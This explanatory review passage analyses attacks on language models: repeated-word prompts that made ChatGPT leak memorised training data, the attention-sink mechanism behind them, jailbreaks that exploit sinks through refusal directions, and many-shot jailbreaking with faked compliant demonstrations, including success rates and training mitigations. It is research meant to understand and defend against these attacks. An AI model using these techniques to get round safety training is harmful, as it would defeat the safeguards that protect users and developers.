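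Ko and colleagues also tested three Llama models with chat training, and none leaked any passages. On Llama 2 70B, which has no chat training, prompts made of random Wikipedia snippets produced memorised text in 8.6% of responses, far more than repeated tokens did. Repeating a word is therefore a poor way to extract data from most models. It seems to have worked on ChatGPT because the model had memorised a lot and the repetition got past its chat training, though nobody outside OpenAI can directly check how much it memorised.

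### Does this show that repetition defeats safety training?

Nasr and colleagues describe their method as undoing ChatGPT's alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and harmless. That description is fair if it refers only to keeping training data private. Their result is much weaker evidence that repeating a word would also make a model answer harmful requests.

None of the prompts in these experiments asked for anything harmful. To answer a harmful request, a model has to keep responding to the prompt, but a diverging model writes unrelated text, so the person asking can't choose what comes out. Some of the text was unpleasant, and an automated tool rated 133 of the extracted samples as more likely toxic than not, but offensive web text that appears by chance is different from usable help with a crime.

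It is also unclear which part of the training failed. ChatGPT might normally have produced little memorised text because its developers had trained it not to recite, or because a chatbot replies to a text instead of continuing it. When the researchers gave it the start of a memorised sentence about the BBC's staff numbers and asked it to carry on, it commented that the information was incomplete. Either explanation could account for that reply. If ChatGPT was mostly just replying as a chatbot does, the repeated word disrupted a habit of conversation, and the case is weak evidence about refusals.

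Breitenbach and Wood's experiments are more relevant to whether repetition can override training. When they put thousands of copies of a word between two questions, GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second. This suggests that repetition can weaken the effect of earlier instructions while the model still responds to later ones. But those instructions were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that repetition weakens refusals, which come from training. Neither Breitenbach and Wood nor Nasr and colleagues tested this directly by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without the repeated words and comparing how often it refused.

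The case gives a reason to distrust reassuring test results. ChatGPT looked safer than much smaller models on the standard memorisation test, even though its weights contained the memorised text. Safety training might likewise teach a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the harmful knowledge. The evidence for that comes from separate research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues cite jailbreaks as a different kind of attack from their own.

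## 2023 to 2026: How repeated tokens come to draw excess attention

The leading explanation of repeated-token divergence came from work on an engineering problem. While a model generates text, software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, this store fills the computer's memory, and an obvious way to save space is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that this can ruin a model's predictions as soon as the first few tokens are dropped. When Llama 2 13B read a 65,000-token book, its perplexity was 5,158 if it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 if it could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

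Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention scores in Llama 2 7B over 256 short sentences and found that every layer above the lowest two attended heavily to the first token. They named such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

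Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Xiao and colleagues propose that models learn in training to put this unneeded attention on a single token. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the first token gets a weight of 0.937 and each of the others gets 0.0063. If the software deletes the first token, the other ten share all the attention and get 0.1 each, about sixteen times as much as before. A head that had almost no effect now adds an average of ten irrelevant tokens to the hidden state. The damage varies between models. Falcon 7B's perplexity was 12.12 with its first four tokens and 17.90 without them.

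Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested whether the sum-to-one rule causes sinks. They trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, and no sinks appeared. In ordinary training of a model with about 60 million parameters, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They didn't appear when there was too little training data.

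Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama 2 7B, this share was 92.5% before chat training and 92.9% after it. It was still 90.1% when the input was random tokens. Sinks therefore come from pretraining, and chat training barely changes them.

Sinks may also keep the hidden states of different tokens from becoming too similar to tell apart, which can happen after many layers of mixing through attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks limit this mixing because a head that attends to the sink moves little information between the other tokens. If they are right, larger models should have stronger sinks, and in Llama 3.1 405B almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the beginning-of-sequence token.

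Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. That fits the theory, although removing a token the model normally receives may itself make the model less stable. Their clearest example is a head in Gemma's first layer that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing.

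Researchers have proposed several other functions for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, 2026) suggests that models mix information widely in the early layers, compress it with little further mixing in the middle layers, and refine it in the final ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that the sink is an empty slot with the view that models store information there for later use. These two views conflict, but idling and protection against over-mixing are compatible, since a head that idles also mixes less.

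### Very large values in the hidden state

Later layers need some signal of which token is the sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the sink's hidden state are thousands of times larger than the rest. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, a layer's hidden states contain about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are this large. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The large values always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), such values in Gemma 3 exceeded the maximum of a common 16-bit format, about 65,000, and caused errors.

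When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of typical values to zero made no difference. Setting the four to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model's accuracy depends on these values being large but not on their varying with the text. In the layers after the massive activations appear, most tokens get negative attention scores and the tokens with massive activations get slightly positive ones, so the softmax gives those tokens most of the weight.

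*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces one token's extreme values to a few early feed-forward networks that amplify one particular direction, with an output that grows as the square of the input. Later layers preserve the result because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to a single number in the input to such a network, at a position fixed for each model.

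Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard size. If a hidden state contains massive values, rescaling shrinks its other values. Tokens with these massive values therefore end up with nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key, whatever words they stand for. A repeated "poem" with massive activations would attract attention in the same way as a beginning-of-sequence token.

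Not every model follows this route, so an explanation that holds for Llama may not hold for others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations but sinks persisted. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds a different circuit in GPT-2, which represents word order differently from Llama. Models that lack any one part of that circuit still form sinks.

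### How a repeated word passes for a first token

Yona and colleagues traced the sink in Llama 2 7B back to the first layer:

1. In the first attention layer, heads favour tokens other than the current one. The causal mask leaves the first token nothing else to attend to, so its attention output contains only its own value. Later tokens in ordinary text get a mixture.
2. This difference acts as a mark. It separates first tokens from all others so cleanly that a single neuron in the first feed-forward network can distinguish them.
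3. In the second layer, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's hidden state.
4. In later layers, this enlarged hidden state attracts attention from the tokens that follow.

The circuit detects a token whose attention output is unmixed, rather than detecting position directly, and a run of identical tokens can produce the same output. If every token that a head attends to has the value 10, the weighted average is 10 whatever the attention weights are. The first layer then marks the copies as first tokens, the sink neurons enlarge the copies' hidden states, and later layers give the copies the attention that normally goes to the sink.

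This explains why Nasr and colleagues saw repeated tokens in LLaMA 7B come to resemble the beginning-of-sequence token. It may also explain why repeating multi-token words did not make the GPT-3.5 models they tested diverge. When two different tokens alternate, each copy receives a mixture of two values, which the first layer can normally distinguish from a single value. But the rule can't be strict, because Breitenbach and Wood later made the same family of models diverge with phrases. Yona and colleagues also found that some non-identical tokens can activate the sink neurons together.

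Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the first step of this account directly in five open models. In ordinary text, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads in which this token became a sink rose from 0.7% to 84.0% in Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 50.9% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 3.7% to 15.1% in Mistral 7B. Applying this restriction in three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect in most of the models.

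They then gave the models 64 copies of one token without a beginning-of-sequence token. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they put a different token near the start, these activations disappeared from the positions after it. The effects were much weaker and less consistent in Mistral and Pythia 1B. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 4B and in BLOOM, where every position in a run of repeated tokens behaves like a sink.

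Gu and colleagues explain that in Llama and Mistral models, repeated tokens spread the sink across the whole run. Their measure counts only heads that give more than 30% of their attention to the first token. If 64 tokens are all marked alike, they share the attention and none of them can reach 30%. The measure therefore falls to zero and they report that the sink disappears, which seems to contradict some of the other results. They also prove that in models with Llama's type of position encoding, an unbroken run of one token from the very start of the input has identical hidden states at every position.

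### Counting copies and switching off neurons

In a real prompt, a beginning-of-sequence token and usually an instruction come before the repeated word, so the copies initially receive a mixture of values. Yona and colleagues measured how the size of the hidden state grew as they added copies after such an opening. Creating a sink took between 450 and 4,000 copies, depending on the model.

The researchers then set the output of the sink neurons to zero, and the hidden states of both the repeated tokens and the beginning-of-sequence token shrank. The same happened in LLaMA 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between attention patterns, because it shows that the same few neurons produce the large hidden states of both kinds of token.

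Switching these neurons off everywhere is no remedy, since a model needs massive activations at its first token. The patch that Yona and colleagues designed leaves that token alone. It records the sink neuron's value at the second token, which in ordinary text is not a sink, and uses that value at all later positions, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. They tested the patched models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

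| Model | Copies needed to create a sink | Sink neurons | Change in benchmark scores after the patch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | Not reported |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. The largest drop, 1.83 points, was for LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, so the patch may have made that model slightly worse. They demonstrated the benefit less thoroughly, giving examples of prompts that no longer caused divergence but not measuring how often the patch worked.

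Each generation of Llama needed more copies of a word to create an attention sink than the one before, for reasons that remain unclear. The number also depends on the word. In Llama 2 7B, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink.

### Why a long run outweighs the rest of the prompt

Yona and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens as the number of copies grows. Let $S_n$ be a prompt that consists of $k$ fixed prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token $x$, and let $S^*$ be the token $x$ alone, with nothing before it. If $T$ is the Transformer, then

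$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \left\| T(S_n)_{n+k} - T(S^*)_1 \right\| = 0.$$

As $x$ is repeated more times, the hidden state of the last copy approaches that of a single $x$ with no context. The model predicts the next token from this hidden state, so in the limit it predicts as if the instruction, the chat format and the other copies were absent.

The reason is the dilution that the softmax causes. For a model with one layer, let $a_j$ be the attention that the last copy gives to prefix token $j$, let $v_j$ be that token's value, and let $v$ be the value shared by all copies of $x$. The copies receive whatever attention the prefix doesn't, so the attention output is

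$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j v_j + \Big(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\Big) v.$$

For a lone $x$ the output is just $v$. The difference between the two is $\sum_{j} a_j (v_j - v)$, which depends entirely on how much attention the prefix still gets. Scores in a trained model can only differ by a limited amount, so no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ for some constant $\delta$. If $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, the difference is at most

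$$\frac{2 r k e^{\delta}}{n},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

If 10 prefix tokens and 1,000 copies of a repeated token all have equal attention scores, the prefix gets $10/1{,}010$ of the attention, or about 1%. With 50 copies it would get 17%, and with 4,000 it would get 0.25%.

Equal scores are the simplest case, but the first-layer heads in Llama 2 give higher scores to tokens that differ from the current one. If each prefix token scored 3 points higher than a copy, it would get as much attention as about 20 copies, because $e^3$ is about 20. After 1,000 copies, the prefix would then keep 17% of the attention, instead of 1% with equal scores. This would help explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies, and why a single different token stopped the effect in Kiya and colleagues' 64-token sequences.

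The published proof for models with many layers skips a step. It treats each layer's output for the last copy as depending only on that copy's hidden state, but attention also draws on earlier copies that have not yet converged. The same argument fills this gap, because for any chosen distance from the limit, only a fixed number of early positions are farther away, and their combined attention weight also goes to zero as $n$ grows.

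Dilution and marking can reinforce each other. Suppose the 1,000 copies have become sinks with a score of 5 in a later layer, while the 10 prefix tokens are ordinary, with a score of 0. The prefix's share of attention then drops from about 1% to less than 0.01%. In a real prompt, the beginning-of-sequence token is also a sink and would keep somewhat more attention, but it contains no instructions.

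The theorem doesn't give the number of copies at which a model will start to diverge. A context window may be too short to reach that number, which is one possible reason why some words create no sink. The theorem also applies only to the last token of an unbroken run, so if a question follows the run, it doesn't describe the hidden state of the current token. The patch only stops the sink neurons from responding and doesn't remove dilution. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that models with causal masks remain vulnerable to repeated tokens in principle.

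### The missing link to leaked text

The evidence for this account gets weaker with each step. Forcing a token to attend to itself creates a sink, and switching off the sink neurons shrinks the hidden states of repeated tokens. It is less clear how excess attention to the copies leads the model to output a particular piece of unrelated text. A plausible explanation is that heads that attend mostly to sinks pass on very little information, which would produce the kind of reset that Nasr and colleagues suspected in ChatGPT. Nobody has traced this final step through a model's later layers.

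The link to training data is weaker still. As an example of a leak, Yona and colleagues present a passage about 3D printing that Pythia 12B wrote after 50 copies of a common word. The passage paraphrases a web page in the model's training data rather than copying it, so it would fail the 50-token test that Nasr and colleagues used.

It is also doubtful that a sink caused it. Pythia isn't one of the four models where Yona and colleagues found sink neurons, and 50 copies is far fewer than any of those models needed. In the later tests by Kiya and colleagues, Pythia 1B showed the weakest sink effect of the five models, although the 12-billion-parameter version might differ. Yona and colleagues say they can't explain how training data leaks through attention sinks.

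The account is therefore good evidence about why several open models stop repeating a word. It doesn't establish why ChatGPT released so much memorised text, because outside researchers can't inspect that model's neurons. Even the open models shared only the later part of the circuit, and the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2. Other effects of repetition may have different causes. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), which studies how repeated text in a prompt affects a model's ability to retrieve information from that prompt, notes a resemblance to attention sinks but doesn't claim the same mechanism.

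### Can a sink weaken a refusal?

None of the experiments above involved harmful requests. Other research connects attention to refusals through the refusal direction, a direction in a model's hidden states whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. To find it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the hidden state of the last token at some layer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average:

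$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\left\|\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}\right\|}.$$

For a prompt with hidden state $h$, the dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far the state points in the refusal direction $r$. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with a harmful average of (5, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The refusal direction would then be (1, 0), and a prompt with hidden state (4, 3) would have a refusal component of 4.

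*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the main evidence for this, from work by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models. Adding the refusal direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones and preserved their general abilities. A single direction is a simplification, since *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) cites several studies in which refusal occupies more than one dimension. The same paper finds a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention. Strengthening this direction after detecting a harmful prompt cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0%. A refusal direction therefore doesn't depend on attention sinks, but sinks could still affect it in a Transformer.

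*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines adversarial suffixes, which are specially constructed strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request. It reports that tokens in these suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of those sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced attack success by up to 84%.

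The 276% rise must be relative, because a success rate can't increase by more than 100 percentage points. An attack that worked on 10% of requests would then work on about 38%. If the fall is relative as well, an attack that worked on 50% of requests would drop to 8%. Both figures are the largest effects found, so typical effects are smaller. Still, the researchers changed the sinks' influence and observed the result, which is better evidence of causation than finding sinks in successful suffixes.

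The study traces the effect to small changes that the sink tokens cause along the refusal direction. These changes add up over the layers and suppress the refusal component. To continue the invented example, if sinks reduced a component of 4 by 0.1 in each of 20 layers, only 2 would be left. The model might then answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

Earlier studies had also connected jailbreaks with attention. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, report a change in attention that recurs across jailbreak attacks, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links the most widely effective suffixes to a strong hold on the model's attention. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) complicates the account. It finds that the refusal direction remains strongly active in the middle layers, and looks for the source of this robustness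 in attention heads in earlier layers. This result is compatible with the account if sinks weaken the refusal component without erasing it, or if most of the suppression happens in later layers.

The claim that plain repetition weakens refusals in the same way would be an inference. Repeated words and adversarial suffixes can both create sinks, but so can full stops, line breaks and beginning-of-sequence tokens, and models still refuse harmful requests that contain those. A sink helps an attacker only if it pushes the hidden states away from refusal. Attackers construct suffixes to defeat refusals, but there is no particular reason to expect a repeated ordinary word to push the hidden states in that direction.

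The convergence theorem gives another reason for doubt. If the harmful request comes before a long run of copies, dilution reduces the request's influence along with everything else's, and a model can't answer a request that no longer affects its output. If the request comes after the run, the theorem doesn't apply. A shorter run might still weaken a refusal while leaving the request enough influence for the model to answer it. Testing this would require measuring the refusal component and the refusal rate as the number of copies increases, and Yona and colleagues measured neither.

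## 2024: Hundreds of examples in a prompt override refusal

At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more. On 2 April 2024, Anil and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, announced that the larger windows had made a known weakness much more serious. Other researchers had already tried to jailbreak models with a handful of demonstrations, but safety training was fairly effective against such short prompts. When Anil and colleagues used up to 256 demonstrations, the models began to answer requests they normally refused.

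Anil and colleagues tested refusals directly, unlike the studies of repeated words. They kept the final requests the same and put more examples before them. Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so this design can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length. Later researchers studied that question.

### Five models and three kinds of task

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. They left out Google's models because Google did not provide the token probabilities they needed. They ran the personality test described below on all five models, but most of the other results come from Claude 2.0 alone.

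The team got its demonstrations from an internal model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled hundreds of these question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the request they wanted answered, and sent it all in a single prompt.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" used three kinds of task. The first was harmful requests in four categories, with about 2,500 questions in each. A classifier based on Claude 2.0 identified refusals, and it matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases. The second was yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, where the demonstrations gave the answers of someone with that trait. The third used 568 harmless questions, on subjects like cooking or buying a guitar, and the demonstrations contained insulting replies to them.

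### How often the attack worked

On harmful requests, Claude 2.0 almost never complied after 8 demonstrations, but complied with more than half of the requests in three of the four categories after 205:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
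| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 requests. That would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for rates near 50%. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, about 340 per demonstration, and the success rate was still rising at that length.

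Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. The table supports the first claim, but the second overstates the attack's success on harmful requests, since Claude 2.0 still refused about three in five of the violent or hateful ones after 205 demonstrations.

The summary fits the other two tasks better. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the psychopathic answer almost every time. A model answering these yes-or-no questions at random would give that answer half the time, so the test is weaker than it may seem. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in half of its responses after about 8 demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour. Safety training may have targeted violence more than rudeness, but the study did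 not test that explanation.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier method that needs no access to a model's weights had reached 2%. Different automated judges produced the two figures, but they agreed on 91% of a large sample, and their disagreements are unlikely to explain the gap.

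### A power law for demonstrations

Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses. Because of the causal mask, a single pass over a prompt with 100 demonstrations also gives a measurement for every shorter series.

On every task, the average negative log-likelihood after $n$ demonstrations followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

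- $C$ sets the height of the curve. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the negative log-likelihood after one demonstration.
- $\alpha$ sets how quickly further demonstrations make the harmful response more likely.
- $K$ is the level that the curve approaches as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. If $K$ is zero, the harmful response eventually becomes almost certain. If $K$ is 5, its probability levels off at around $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%.

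When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\log(\text{NLL}) = \log C - \alpha \log n.$$

The intercept of this line is $\log C$, and its steepness, which the researchers call the slope, is $\alpha$. Training makes the harmful response less likely at every length if it raises the intercept, and weakens the effect of adding demonstrations if it reduces the slope.

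Suppose that $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the negative log-likelihood is $C/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose also that an attacker needs it to fall to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. If $C$ is 8, this takes $8^2 = 64$ demonstrations. If training doubles $C$ to 16, it takes $16^2 = 256$, four times as many. The table shows the probability of the harmful response in both cases, and in a third case where training reduces the slope instead:

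| Demonstrations | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling $C$ makes the harmful response about 3,000 times less likely after one demonstration. A developer who tested only short prompts would see a huge improvement, but an attacker would need only four times as many demonstrations to reach a 37% chance of the harmful response. With the lower slope, tests on short prompts would show no improvement, but the attacker would need about a billion demonstrations to reach 37%.

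How many more demonstrations the attacker needs depends on the slope. Doubling $C$ multiplies the number by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 16 when $\alpha = 0.25$. A higher intercept blocks the attack if the context window is too short to hold that many demonstrations, but only until the developer lengthens the window enough or the attacker finds a way to lower the intercept.

The real curves are harder to interpret than this example. A negative log-likelihood adds up over every token of one particular response, so for detailed answers to harmful requests the values were in the hundreds, even at prompt lengths where Claude 2.0 often complied. So the curve can't be converted into a success rate. The personality questions avoid this problem because their answers are yes or no.

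The line is also straight only once there are enough demonstrations, and the formula is undefined for a prompt with none. Anil and colleagues found that a modified formula fitted the psychopathy results better at small numbers:

$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K.$$

This version is finite at $n = 0$. It also has an extra adjustable number, $n_c$, which makes a close fit easier.

### Training raised the intercept but not the slope

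Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during Claude's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so harmful responses became less likely for any given number of demonstrations. Neither reduced the slope, so each doubling of the demonstrations still lowered the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response by about the same proportion as before.

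Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model's probabilities concentrate on its top choices, which would shift the negative log-likelihood without changing what the model prefers. The team checked this by rescaling the model's output probabilities, which produced only a small shift compared with the rise in the intercept. A change in concentration therefore can't be the main explanation for the rise.

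They then trained models to resist the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, each ending with a harmless response. The training prompts contained up to ten demonstrations, and the test prompts contained up to 30. The intercept rose during training, but the slope for harmful responses hardly changed.

The slope for harmless responses did fall, reaching around zero after enough fine-tuning. Adding examples of good behaviour no longer made good behaviour more likely, because the model had learned to give harmless answers without them. Harmful examples still raised the probability of harmful answers.

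The team ran the reinforcement learning experiment on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. They replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations, and a scoring model penalised harmful responses. The intercept again rose and the slope stayed the same. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to the attack made no qualitative difference. $K$ also did not shift significantly in any of the training experiments, so there was no sign of a new limit on how likely a harmful response could become.

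In the announcement, Anil and colleagues write that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

The results on targeted training are too limited to show that training can't stop this attack. A model trained to ignore ten bad examples may not have learned to ignore a hundred, and the tests stopped at 30, so the prediction for hundreds of demonstrations is an extrapolation. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations and found that the slope flattened substantially. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. Anil and colleagues leave open that a different kind of fine-tuning could work, and say that it would have to reduce the slope or raise $K$.

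### Larger models needed fewer examples

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful response, and their slopes were steeper. Anil and colleagues connect this with larger models often being better at in-context learning. They find the trend worrying because larger models could also do the most harm.

Model size does not always affect the slope. The team also tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA and on a set of school mathematics problems. There the data fitted a formula in which the slope is the same for every model and size affects only the level that the curve approaches. The larger models did better for any given number of examples, but they didn't improve faster as the number grew. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. The evidence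 that larger models are more vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn bad behaviour from examples faster.

### Changing the format or the topic

A developer might try to detect the attack by looking for the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. On the insult task, Anil and colleagues swapped the two markers, translated them, or replaced them with the labels "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept but hardly affected the slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, perhaps because safety training had used only the standard format.

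Inside the model, unfamiliar labels came to work like the standard ones. The researchers found a direction by subtracting the average hidden state at user markers from the average at assistant markers, much as others compute a refusal direction. They then replaced the markers in 100 conversations with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Within the first few exchanges, the hidden states at these words aligned with the roles the words stood for. A filter that removes the standard markers may therefore make the attack harder without preventing a model from recognising the pattern.

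The topic of the demonstrations mattered more than the format. When the final request was about deception and all the demonstrations were about discrimination, the attack failed. When the demonstrations covered every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with deception included. In most other categories, leaving out the topic of the final request weakened the attack, but its success rate still rose with the number of demonstrations.

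This may mean that varied examples lead a model to continue a general pattern of compliance, whereas examples on a single topic lead it to comply only on that topic. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could work as a "universal" jailbreak, but they didn't build one. In their HarmBench results, using demonstrations from the same category as the final request also made the attack more effective, especially when there were few of them. The importance of variety is in dispute, since *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that repeating a single example many times can be enough on Llama models.

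Combining the demonstrations with other jailbreaks had mixed results. A method that sets a model's helpfulness against its safety training raised the probability of a harmful response at every prompt length, and combined attacks brought the HarmBench success rate to around 40%. An adversarial suffix greatly increased the probability of a harmful response when there were no demonstrations, but added much less when there were many. The researchers suspect that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt. A suffix they optimised for a prompt with ten demonstrations didn't show the same sensitivity to length.

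### Ordinary tasks follow the same kind of curve

Anil and colleagues also gave the base model of Claude 2.0, which had no safety training, demonstrations from six sets of harmless questions covering logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws. The researchers conclude that the attack probably relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, so they warn that blocking the attack could damage in-context learning.

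This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape, and a power law with three adjustable numbers can fit many sets of data. The result on harmless demonstrations gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that training can reduce the slope for one kind of behaviour. The study does not establish whether training could do this for harmful behaviour alone. Anil and colleagues include a simplified model of attention that would produce a power law, but they did not test whether real models work that way.

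### What an attacker needs

The attack requires no optimisation and no access to a model's weights, but in its standard form the attacker has to write the assistant's side of the earlier conversation. In 2024, ChatGPT and Claude's own website didn't allow that, so the attacker needed the programming interface that companies sell to developers. In the formatting tests, the attack also worked with other labels for the two speakers, which suggests that this barrier may be weaker than it looks.

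An attacker also needs hundreds of harmful answers. Anil and colleagues used an unreleased model to write theirs, but they note that public models without safety training could also write them. For the HarmBench test, they reused answers that other researchers had published. The attack is harder for someone who wants dangerous knowledge and has no examples of it. The results on varied topics suggest that examples of other kinds of harm can partly make up for the missing ones. But the categories they tested, such as deception and discrimination, require much less expertise than building a weapon, so the study gives only limited evidence about that case.

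The size of the model's context window also limits the attack. Llama 2 70B could process only 4,096 tokens, enough for about 12 demonstrations of the length used for harmful requests. It was vulnerable on the personality questions only because they were short enough for many to fit. A developer could prevent the attack by keeping the window small, but Anil and colleagues reject this because it would make the model less useful.

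### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, measured similar curves for seven models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled each model's context window with demonstrations from reasoning tests, personality questions and harmful requests based on HarmBench. The power law had an average error of 0.168 on their scale, compared with 0.160 to 0.164 for three other formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Newer models therefore still respond predictably to examples, but the data don't show that a power law is the correct formula. The choice of formula matters most for prompts longer than anyone has tested, because formulas that agree over the measured range can give different predictions beyond it.

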